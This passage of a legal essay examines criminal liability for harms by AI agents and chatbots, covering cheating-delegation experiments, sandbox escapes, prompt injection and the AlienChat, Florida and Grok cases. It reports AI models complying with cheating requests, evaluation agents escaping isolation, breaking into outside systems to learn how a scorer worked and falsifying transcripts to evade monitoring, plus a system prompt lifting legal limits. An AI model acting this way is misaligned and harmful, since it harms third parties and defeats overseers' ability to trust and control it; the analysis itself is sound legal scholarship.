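A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. The participants described about a quarter of their own instructions as requests to cheat, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. But about half of the human agents refused such requests, although they were paid to comply.

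A second version of the experiment, in which the cheating consisted of evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, gave similar results. Across the two versions, humans complied with roughly 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. The models complied with about 95% in the dice game and 60% in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's prompt was the best remedy. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are poor evidence of how a current agent behaves.

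The findings about people are more useful to a court. The experiments are good evidence against assuming, as a juror might, that someone who gave only a general goal had nothing to hide. Köbis and colleagues also recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for users to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

The experiments cannot show what any one defendant intended. In the dice game, the only way to earn more was to lie, so "maximize profit" had one obvious meaning, while Krook's user could have made money lawfully. The researchers also counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Even if 85% of people who give vague goals hoped for something dishonest, a court that convicted on that figure alone would convict the honest 15% too. A prosecutor needs evidence about the individual user, such as a message in which the user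 tells a friend he would rather not know how the agent makes the money.

### The laboratories' own agents

The best-documented cases of agents breaking into other people's computers in 2026 happened while AI companies were testing the agents. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and put the agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. Agents escaped through a flaw in a software service and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

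The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

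If a human hacker had written down the agents' reasoning as his own, prosecutors would have excellent evidence of his guilty mind. But a model's reasoning is not evidence that any human shared it, and the attack could go ahead without anyone at OpenAI agreeing with the agents.

Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Australia's government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Independent Florida Alligator's *Who's responsible when AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that officials said the intrusion exposed no personal information. A prosecutor would want to know what instructions the agent had and who at OpenAI read its logs while it was still connected.

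Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts its first scan had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

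- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real.
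- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", meaning the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and partly to "recklessness", meaning a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task. A criminal court assessing recklessness would instead ask whether a human had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

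### What hacking law requires

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 both include recklessness offences, but neither makes it a crime merely to take the risk that an agent will break into someone's computer.

| Offence | Fault required for the access or act | Fault required for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| US, obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation, or beyond it | No damage required |
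| US, reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| US, damage and loss | Intentional access without authorisation | None |
| UK, section 1 | Intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing it is unauthorised | No damage required |
| UK, section 3 | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness about impairing a computer or its data |

The UK has another offence for acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to things like the economy or national security. Recklessness about that damage is enough, but the defendant must again know that the act is unauthorised.

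The closest precedent is probably *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that spread by itself across the early internet. He meant it to be harmless, but it copied itself far faster than he expected and crashed computers across the country. An appeal court upheld his conviction. The prosecution had to prove that he intended to enter computers without authorisation, which he did, but not that he intended the damage.

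OpenAI's staff differ from Morris on that point. They wanted their agents to break into test machines that the company controlled, and a company can authorise attacks on its own computers. Intending to attack one's own machine is not a guilty intention, so a court could not transfer it to an attack on somebody else's. The same is true of Anthropic's staff, who believed that the tests had no internet connection. The misconfiguration may have been careless, but neither statute makes careless hacking an offence.

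Using an agent is not in itself a defence. Section 3 of the British Act covers causing an act as well as doing it, and section 1 does not require the defendant to have a particular computer in mind. A user who tells an agent to get a competitor's price list "from wherever they keep it", knowing that he has no permission, can be guilty even if he does not know which server the agent will enter. If the agent asks whether to use a password it has found and he agrees, his approval is even stronger evidence of a guilty mind.

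A tester who knows that an agent is online cannot claim to have believed it was offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a tester intended the agent to enter computers without permission, and deliberately giving it internet access does not by itself establish that intent.

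### What does a company know after the first escape?

After an earlier incident, a company knows that an agent might break in again, but not that it will. The difference shrinks as the company learns how often agents do this. Anthropic rebuilt one of its faulty tests as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The rate was roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

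Suppose a company ran the same test 20 times with one of the newer models, knowing the internet connection was live. At a rate of 30%, the chance of at least one such action would be $1-0.7^{20}$, or about 99.9%. An English jury could then find that the tester intended the action if he realised it was virtually certain. An American prosecutor might have more trouble, because in 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the information offence to limit it to people who clearly mean to enter. The rates may also not hold for real systems. In the simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results generalise.

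Several warnings reached different people at OpenAI. OpenAI reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff linked the activity to a cybersecurity test and to another improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a software service. The company fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response were not yet aware of the message board or its significance.

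Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. That would support an accusation of negligence, but it would support one of recklessness only if somebody recognised the risk to outsiders and unreasonably continued.

Whether a court can add these employees' knowledge together depends on the country. In the United States, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of his job and at least partly for its benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, an appeals court went further and let the jury treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have resisted this approach, including the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in a 2010 civil fraud case to combine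 several employees' innocent knowledge into a guilty state of mind.

Even combining employees' knowledge under the Bank of New England rule would not help a prosecutor much here. One OpenAI employee knew that agents had reached the internet, another that they were communicating, and a third that they had taken over a service. Together, these facts show a serious risk, but not that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's computers.

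English courts have traditionally applied a stricter rule, which Krook describes. Under it, a company has a guilty mind only if a senior person who represents its "controlling mind and will" has one. In the prosecution over the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, the judge refused to add together the failings of several employees. Parliament has since widened the rule for some offences to cover senior managers.

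Australian law is the most favourable to prosecutors. Its federal Criminal Code allows a court to attribute fault to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. Krook also cites the theory of "systems intentionality", which treats a company's policies and working practices as evidence of its state of mind. In Krook's view, a developer with a poor safety culture and no proper testing could count as reckless, although applying this idea to AI developers would require changes to the law. This approach would fit the OpenAI timeline better than a search for one guilty employee, but it could make it harder to distinguish a company that accepted a danger from one that was merely badly organised.

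The logs on OpenAI's own systems contained the agents' written reasoning, which described the attack while it was happening. But courts attribute to a company what its people know, and people don't know what is in a log they haven't opened. Wilful blindness could apply if an employee suspected that agents had escaped and avoided opening the logs for that reason. The known facts don't point to that.

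Companies therefore have a legal reason to investigate less, since every incident they find makes it harder to deny knowledge of the next one. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. METR acknowledged that its work on the Hugging Face attack might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this worry influenced its drafting and editing. Prosecutors will discourage investigation further if they treat the most thorough company as the guiltiest.

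### Investigations, and a civil suit

No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over these intrusions by early December 2026. The independent investigations that have become public concern the agents' behaviour and were not designed to establish whether a person committed a crime. METR looked mostly at a single week in July. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and the earlier escapes during training, so METR's report does not settle what OpenAI's managers knew. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks.

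California filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A prosecutor would have to prove much more, because a result can be reasonably foreseeable even if nobody at the company foresaw it, let alone intended it. A prosecutor would also normally have to meet a higher standard of proof. A win for California would not convict anyone of a crime, although the case could bring out emails and testimony that interest prosecutors.

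### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Sometimes an agent breaks the law because a stranger told it to. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to sort a folder of invoices, and one of them contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the firm's client list to an outside address. The accountant cannot see the instruction, but the agent reads it and may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Krook lists it among the ways an agent can depart from its user's wishes.

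In this case the stranger has a guilty mind. He wanted the client list, knew he had no right to it and caused the accountant's software to fetch it, which fits section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act well. Coco discusses a wartime equivalent, in which a cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals and refugee shelters. Coco would treat the specialist as the direct perpetrator and the enemy's weapon as his tool. The soldiers who deployed the weapon did not know about the sabotage and did not intend to attack civilians.

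In practice, the stranger may be hard to find because he may be anonymous and abroad. A guilty user can also invent a stranger to blame. In 2003 Aaron Caffrey, a British teenager, stood trial for an attack that disabled computers at the Port of Houston. He said hackers had planted a program on his machine. Investigators found no trace of such a program, but he argued it could have deleted itself, and the jury acquitted him. A user whose agent has robbed someone could similarly blame a web page that has since changed, and the prosecution would have to disprove his story.

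Users who ignore warnings are harder to classify. If the accountant knows that his agent often obeys hidden text and still lets it open emails from strangers, he has taken a risk with his clients' data. He has not hacked anyone, because he didn't want the intrusion or know it was happening, but his clients may be able to sue him.

The Hugging Face attack shows that an AI agent, not just a person, can write planted instructions. METR found that one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others through the message board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent. Those nine were acting on instructions from another of OpenAI's agents, not from OpenAI itself, so a prosecutor who traced the messages back would find more software rather than a human author.

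### What could fill the gap?

In *"Hard AI Crime"* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor argue for moving the discussion from blame to deterrence. They consider an advanced trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it. They think nobody deserves punishment for that, but that a rational agent may still respond to penalties because it weighs them when deciding what to do. They therefore propose a regime, separate from criminal law, aimed at deterring the machine.

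The idea comes from the economic theory of crime. An agent that only maximises expected profit breaks the law if

$$b > p \times s$$

where $b$ is the gain, $p$ the chance of detection and $s$ the penalty. If manipulating a market would earn £10,000 and regulators catch one case in 20, the penalty has to exceed £200,000. The advantage of such a regime is that it would not need to find a human to blame. It also avoids pretending that software can feel guilt.

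Krook doubts that anyone can punish an agent in practice. A user can replace a penalised copy with a new one, and penalising the whole model also affects millions of copies that did nothing wrong. A deeper problem is that today's agents are language models, which may not weigh penalties as the formula assumes. In Anthropic's experiments, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when given stronger hints that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

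Agents that respond to penalties may do so by hiding what they did. The agents in OpenAI's test wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. METR found that the agents researched ways to falsify those transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsification. In the formula, they were trying to reduce $p$. Deterrence would therefore require monitoring that the agents cannot tamper with.

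Coco would keep responsibility with humans and consider changing what prosecutors must prove. One option is to make negligence enough, so that someone who deploys a system without sufficient caution could be guilty even if he never noticed the danger. Another, which Coco takes from the legal scholar Christine Carpenter, is strict liability for "ultrahazardous" uses of AI, where the possible harm is great and reasonable care cannot remove the risk. A third would extend military commanders' responsibility for their subordinates' crimes into a general duty to take feasible steps to prevent harm.

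The law deliberately sets a high standard of fault for the war crimes that Coco discusses. A commander who fails to test a weapon properly has done something seriously wrong, but calling him a war criminal puts him in the same category as one who orders a massacre. Strict liability could even convict someone who had taken every reasonable precaution. A duty to take feasible steps is easier to defend, because it punishes the defendant for his own failure without treating the machine's act as his choice.

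For ordinary users, Krook suggests adapting the Animals Act 1971, a civil statute that makes keepers of dangerous animals in England liable for the damage the animals do. A user who knew that his agent was dangerous would be responsible once he lost control of it, whatever he had intended. Krook admits that this still depends on the user's knowledge, and that an agent may show no sign of danger before it first breaks the law.

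## When do the operator and the developer share the guilt?

Operators and developers are most likely to share the guilt when they steered their product towards the illegal output. In the United States, knowing that some customers misuse the product usually doesn't make them guilty. A court in Shanghai has sentenced two people to prison over sexual conversations between their chatbot and its users. Their appeal depends on what caused the model to produce the sexual content.

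### The AlienChat convictions

AlienChat was an app on which people talked to AI companions. Its two creators launched it in May 2023. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that they marketed it to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support. They wrote the system prompts and connected the app to overseas language models without the security assessment and registration that China requires. They did not train a model themselves, so they acted mostly as operators, although news reports call them developers.

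By April 2024, when users reported the app and the police arrested its creators, it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom were paying. According to Cao, it had collected more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees.

The trial court relied heavily on the wording of the system prompts, which it treated as proof of intent. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that the two defendants had told the model that "explicit sexual content is allowed" and that it did not have to respect moral, ethical or legal limits. The court also found that the pair had changed the prompts to make sexual conversations run more smoothly, not to improve the app's performance. Their review system checked only the characters' backgrounds, not what the users and the model wrote.

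Investigators randomly sampled 150 paying users, whose chats contained 12,495 segments. They classed 3,618 segments, about 29%, as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users had at least one. Prosecutors charged the two defendants with disseminating obscene material for profit. The court accepted that private chats did not count as dissemination, and convicted the pair of producing the material instead. In September 2025 it sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

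Both defendants appealed. The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* reports the arguments of Zhou Xiaoyang, who represents one of the defendants, identified by the pseudonym Wang. Zhou says Wang edited the prompt only to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. But Zhou also says the prompt included a line stating that explicit sexual content was "expected", which is closer to requesting such content than to permitting it. Wang's best answer is probably that the line was there to prevent refusals, because a chatbot that breaks off whenever a conversation becomes intimate is a poor companion.

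### What made the model write obscene replies?

The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court began hearing the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned it to obtain expert opinions. Zhou told reporters that the main dispute was over what had caused the obscene output and how far the defendants' prompts had contributed to it. The judges were open to hearing expert witnesses but wanted to consider how authoritative those witnesses were. As of 20 January, they had not set a new hearing date, according to MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026).

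The trial court found that the model would not have kept producing obscene content if the defendants had not repeatedly modified the prompts. Zhou offers two other causes: the foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic replies anyway, and users led the conversations in that direction.

Zhou also asked for experiments on whether identical prompts would *necessarily* lead to pornographic content. That test is too strict. Suppose the same users would have received obscene replies in 2% of segments under a neutral prompt, and the defendants' wording raised this to 29%. The wording would then have caused most of the obscene segments, although no single reply was inevitable. Had the neutral figure been 27%, the wording would have made little difference. The court's sample doesn't show which is true, because everyone in it was using the modified product.

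Zhou's argument about the foreign models may help Wang on causation, but it could hurt him on intent. Someone who knows that a model easily produces pornography, and tells it to expect explicit content, can hardly be surprised by the result. If Wang did not know this, he needs another explanation for the line in the prompt.

The causal question could also affect the sentences. The trial court stressed that the quantity of material, the number of members and the proceeds all far exceeded the threshold for a crime. If users or the original model were responsible for much of the material, the court can attribute less of it to the defendants.

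### Can there be helpers without a main offender?

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questions whether AlienChat's developers should be punished when none of its users were charged. Yan argues that the developers only provided a tool and at most helped users generate pornography.

Yan's objection is strong if the defendants were helpers, because helping is normally a crime only when someone else commits the offence. The Chinese offence of producing obscene material requires an aim of profit, so a user who chats for pleasure does not commit it. The court therefore had to treat the defendants as producers themselves to convict them, and the central issue became what caused the output.

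The court gave several reasons for treating the defendants as producers. It held that they had played a decisive role, and it cited China's interim rules on generative AI, which give providers a producer's responsibility for generated content. The rules are a weaker reason, because a regulator may sensibly make a company responsible for cleaning up what its chatbot writes without showing that anyone there meant the chatbot to write it. The rules also date from July 2023, after the app's launch, although the court found that the defendants knew about them and failed to comply while the app was running.

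According to Cao, the court also ruled that the software was itself obscene material because it often generated explicit content. On that view, the defendants produced something obscene when they built the software, regardless of what any particular user typed later. But how often it generated explicit content depended partly on its users, so this reasoning also raises the causal question.

An English defence lawyer might cite *Kennedy*, the heroin case, to argue that AlienChat's users broke the chain of causation, because they were adults who chose to steer the conversation towards sex. However, a heroin dealer has finished his part before the customer injects. The model received the defendants' instructions again with every message, so their contribution was still operating when it generated each reply.

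### What would count against a provider in Germany?

German law could make it easier to convict a provider as a helper, because conditional intent is enough and the helper does not have to want the crime. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines what this could mean for people whose models generate CSAM. Public prosecutors and legal scholars separately assessed invented cases, then resolved their disagreements in meetings with computer scientists. Their conclusions interpret the statutes and do not report what German courts have done.

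In all the cases, the main offender is the user, who deliberately requests realistic CSAM and gets it. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the offence, but only if he acted intentionally, not just negligently. German courts cannot convict a company of a crime, so this person would be a researcher, an independent developer or the company's legal representative.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues started with a general-purpose model that anyone can download and varied its properties. The table lists the properties that matter most for the provider's state of mind.

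| Property | What counts against the provider | What helps the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Nudity is among the stated uses; if CSAM is, the intent is clear | Little: a general or unrelated purpose does not rule out liability |
| Moderation | None, or methods that are out of date | State-of-the-art safeguards that reduce the risk to a tolerable level |
| Terms of use | A ban on CSAM can show that the provider foresaw it | Nothing: a ban alone is no shield |
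| Storage | Keeping illegal images after learning of them | Not knowing, or removing them without delay |
| Sharing | Knowing that users share illegal images and allowing it | Not knowing about it |
| Monetisation | Selling users' histories while aware that they contain CSAM | Not knowing what the histories contain |

Sharing or selling histories can change the provider's role as well as the evidence of his mental state. A provider who knowingly sells histories containing CSAM is distributing it himself, so he may be a main offender and not just a helper.

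When a provider's safeguards are judged depends on how it publishes the model. For a downloadable model, they are judged by the state of moderation when the user downloads it. For an online service, which the provider can update, they are judged again at every request. A developer who published a downloadable model in 2024 with the best safeguards of that year, and still offers it in 2026, may therefore be giving new users out-of-date protection.

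If a second company modifies the model, responsibility shifts mainly to whoever changed it last, because the original developer is further removed from the user's crime. For example, if someone added a component specialised in nudity, a prosecutor would look first at that person and only then at the original developer.

The analysis is least convincing on terms of use. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that a ban on CSAM can be evidence that the provider foresaw the risk and accepted it. A ban does show foresight, but conditional intent also requires acceptance, and people often forbid things because they do not accept them. The inference is much fairer when a company does nothing to enforce its ban. If a ban alone counted as evidence of acceptance, lawyers would have a reason to advise providers not to mention CSAM at all.

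Germany's Federal Court of Justice has also held that someone who provides an ordinary professional service is not usually an aider if he merely thinks it possible that a customer will misuse it. That changes if the risk he recognised was so high that he made it his business to support a person evidently inclined to commit a crime. This rule should protect the developer of a general image model with millions of lawful users, but it might not protect the operator of a small website who sees mostly illegal requests.

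Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise providers to host their models instead of releasing them for download. A provider who hosts a model is more likely to learn about illegal use, and then has a duty to act, but can at least block users, update the filter or shut the service down.

### Why is knowledge usually not enough in the United States?

Just Security compares two prosecutions that show how hard it is to prove that a business had the purpose American law requires for aiding a crime.

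Backpage was a classified-ad website that the Justice Department called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. The department seized it in 2018 and charged people involved in running it under the Travel Act, which required proof that they intended to promote or facilitate unlawful activity. Staff had removed explicit offers of sex for money from ads before publishing the ads. They had also coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderation and capped the number of reports sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Two executives pleaded guilty and testified. A jury convicted three more, including the co-founder Michael Lacey, whom it found guilty only of money laundering.

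FedEx shipped drugs for online pharmacies that sold them after customers filled out a questionnaire, with no doctor's examination. Federal agencies and Congress had warned the company that this was illegal, and prosecutors alleged that it kept shipping even after pharmacy owners were arrested. They indicted FedEx in 2014 but dropped the case four days into the trial without explanation. The judge had doubted that they could prove intent. He had also asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy.

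The dropped prosecution of FedEx set no precedent, and its rival UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. But the Supreme Court has since taken a similar view in civil cases. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by the Islamic State in an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for letting the group use their services. The Court held that aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and that offering everyone the same service and failing to remove terrorists does not meet that standard.

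In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court applied the same reasoning to makers of a physical product. Mexico alleged that American gunmakers designed certain guns to appeal to drug cartels and knew that some dealers were supplying the cartels. The Court unanimously held that this was not enough, partly because the designs also appealed to lawful buyers.

The law is less settled when a seller knows what a particular customer intends. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Court held that someone who actively participates in a crime with full advance knowledge of it has sufficient intent. It expressly left open the case of a shopkeeper who sells a gun knowing the buyer's plan but not caring whether it succeeds. A company that receives a clear warning about one user and leaves the account open is closer to that shopkeeper than to FedEx.

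Just Security draws three factors from the Backpage and FedEx cases: how detailed the assistance was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the defendant shaped the business around the crime. FedEx carried parcels for illegal pharmacies as it did for everyone else, while Backpage's advice on rewording advertisements was useful only to people selling something illegal.

The first factor can be weaker evidence of intent when the assistance comes from a model. Detailed help from Backpage's staff was good evidence because somebody had to read an advertisement and decide how to disguise it. A chatbot can give equally detailed help to a murderer without anyone at the company knowing. The detail is then little evidence of intent at the company, unless someone there designed the product to give that kind of help or knew that it was doing so. The other two factors are still good evidence,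 since people still choose which customers a product is for and how to advertise it.

Under these factors, a company that releases a general image model and learns that some people misuse it is relatively safe from a charge of aiding. Someone who trains a component on sexual images of children and promotes it on a forum for such images is more exposed to that charge, because he has given specialised help that hardly anyone could use lawfully.

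### What would a reasonable person take the product to be?

Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed courts in England to convict the maker of an image tool without proof that he wanted anyone to misuse it.

It is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing, including a program or an online service, "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A defendant makes or supplies it for that use if a reasonable person would think so, considering all the circumstances. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

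Suppose a man sells an app called "See Her Naked", which removes clothes from photographs. He says he built it for artists who work with consenting models. An American prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that this was a lie. Under section 99, a reasonable person would judge the app by its name, advertising and function, so the man's private purpose is not decisive. The definition of a generator also does not mention consent, so an app that people use only on pictures of themselves could fall within it.

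Consent is relevant to the main defence, which requires the defendant to prove that he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the thing to create intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The seller of "See Her Naked" would have to do more than make customers tick a box, since he could have checked that the person in the photograph was the person holding the phone. The standard is demanding because it requires "all" reasonable steps, and the Act does not list them.

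There are further defences for people who make or supply a generator to prevent or investigate crime, for the security services, and for work connected with the online safety duties of Ofcom, the communications regulator. Internet providers that merely transmit data are exempt. A website that stores a generator uploaded by a user is also exempt if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it on finding out. That would protect a site where people share image models, but not a company offering its own model, because no user provided that model.

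If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is also guilty. This part of the section does require a guilty mind, so an executive who knew nothing about the product would not be personally liable just because it looked like a generator.

General-purpose models are harder to classify. Most reasonable people would not say that a company supplies an image model for making fake nudes merely because a determined user can make one with it. They might say so of a feature such as a preset that often undresses people. The company could then be guilty even if its engineers had intended milder results. That puts the risk of a badly designed product on the people who can test it, but it also means that careless developers could go to prison.

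### Florida investigates OpenAI

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the accused man, Phoenix Ikner. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said Ikner had asked which gun and ammunition to use and when more people would be on campus.

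The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) bases its legal theory on Florida law, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be guilty as a principal. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder.

OpenAI denies responsibility. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a company spokeswoman as saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal. A fuller statement in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* adds that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes every day.

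Neither argument settles the matter. A human adviser who wants a shooting to succeed can be guilty of aiding it even if every fact he supplies is in the public library, so the availability of the facts is not a complete defence. But supplying such facts is weak evidence of a wish to help, because people ask when a campus is busy for many ordinary reasons. Uthmeier's comparison has a larger weakness, because a jury could examine the intent of a person who gave those answers, while the law does not recognise ChatGPT as having a mind. Prosecutors therefore need a human at OpenAI with the necessary intent, or at least enough evidence to attribute that intent to the company.

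The case looks more like FedEx than Backpage on Just Security's factors. Software composed the advice, even if it was detailed, most ChatGPT users are law-abiding, and Uthmeier has not publicly alleged that OpenAI designed it to attract people planning murders.

Prosecutors might do better with an offence that requires only recklessness, although companies have avoided conviction in two earlier cases involving deaths. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people, alleging that executives knew about a design flaw and ignored it to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the distracted backup driver instead. OpenAI could also argue that its product did not kill anyone directly, since a man decided to shoot.

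Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, think that prosecutors are looking for evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk and kept its design anyway. A New Mexico jury had recently found Meta civilly liable on evidence of that kind, including repeated warnings about harm to children. Florida's subpoena asks for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, and for organisation charts from three dates, including the day of the shooting. The charts could show who was responsible for those policies. The published list does not include internal emails or risk assessments, which would be better evidence of what those people knew.

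Uthmeier also argues that Ikner's questions should have led OpenAI to alert the police. Failing to report something is normally a crime only if the law imposes a duty to report it. If an employee had read the conversation before the shooting and ignored it, the prosecution's case would be much stronger, but Uthmeier has not said publicly that anyone did. OpenAI says it found the account after learning of the shooting.

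The investigation was still under way in September 2026 and by then also covered the murders of two University of South Florida students. In Perry (2026), *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, Uthmeier describes looking into how aware executives were and the "intentionality" behind the design. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that a new law he proposed would make companies criminally liable when an AI product they own, control or distribute participates in a crime. The penalties could include fines and suspension from doing business in Florida. The proposal suggests that Uthmeier is not confident existing law reaches far enough. Legislators cannot consider it before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

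Florida is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a civil case over allegedly deceptive business practices. The state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's argument that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

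Neither side in Florida can rely on California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. It prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to civil claims in California, and the defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability. A similar rule would be difficult to introduce in criminal cases, because a company that says "the model did it" is usually denying that any human had the required state of mind, which the prosecution has to prove anyway.

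### France investigates Grok

The French investigation covers both Grok's own posts and the content it made for users. Police searched the Paris office of the social network X on 3 February 2026. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) lists allegations that Grok posted Holocaust denial and that the company let it create sexualised deepfakes of women and children.

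The main offender may differ between these allegations. When Grok posts a public reply on X, the company's own system publishes the words, so a prosecutor can try to treat the company as the publisher. When a user asks for a deepfake, the user is the obvious main offender and the company looks more like a helper. French law is stricter than American law on helpers, because it covers people who knowingly facilitate an offence, even if they don't want it to succeed. It also allows courts to convict companies, which German law does not.

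Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, did not appear for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported on 7 May that investigating judges had taken over the case. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. Judges can do that only if there is serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, and a trial does not necessarily follow.

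X has denied wrongdoing and called the French investigation politically motivated. Whatever the prosecutors' motives, the judges would still have to decide what people at the companies knew. The most useful evidence would probably be dated complaints about Grok's images and records of how staff responded. An executive who learned that the tool was making images of real people undressed, then left it unchanged, knew much more about what he was facilitating than one who had only heard that image models can be misused.

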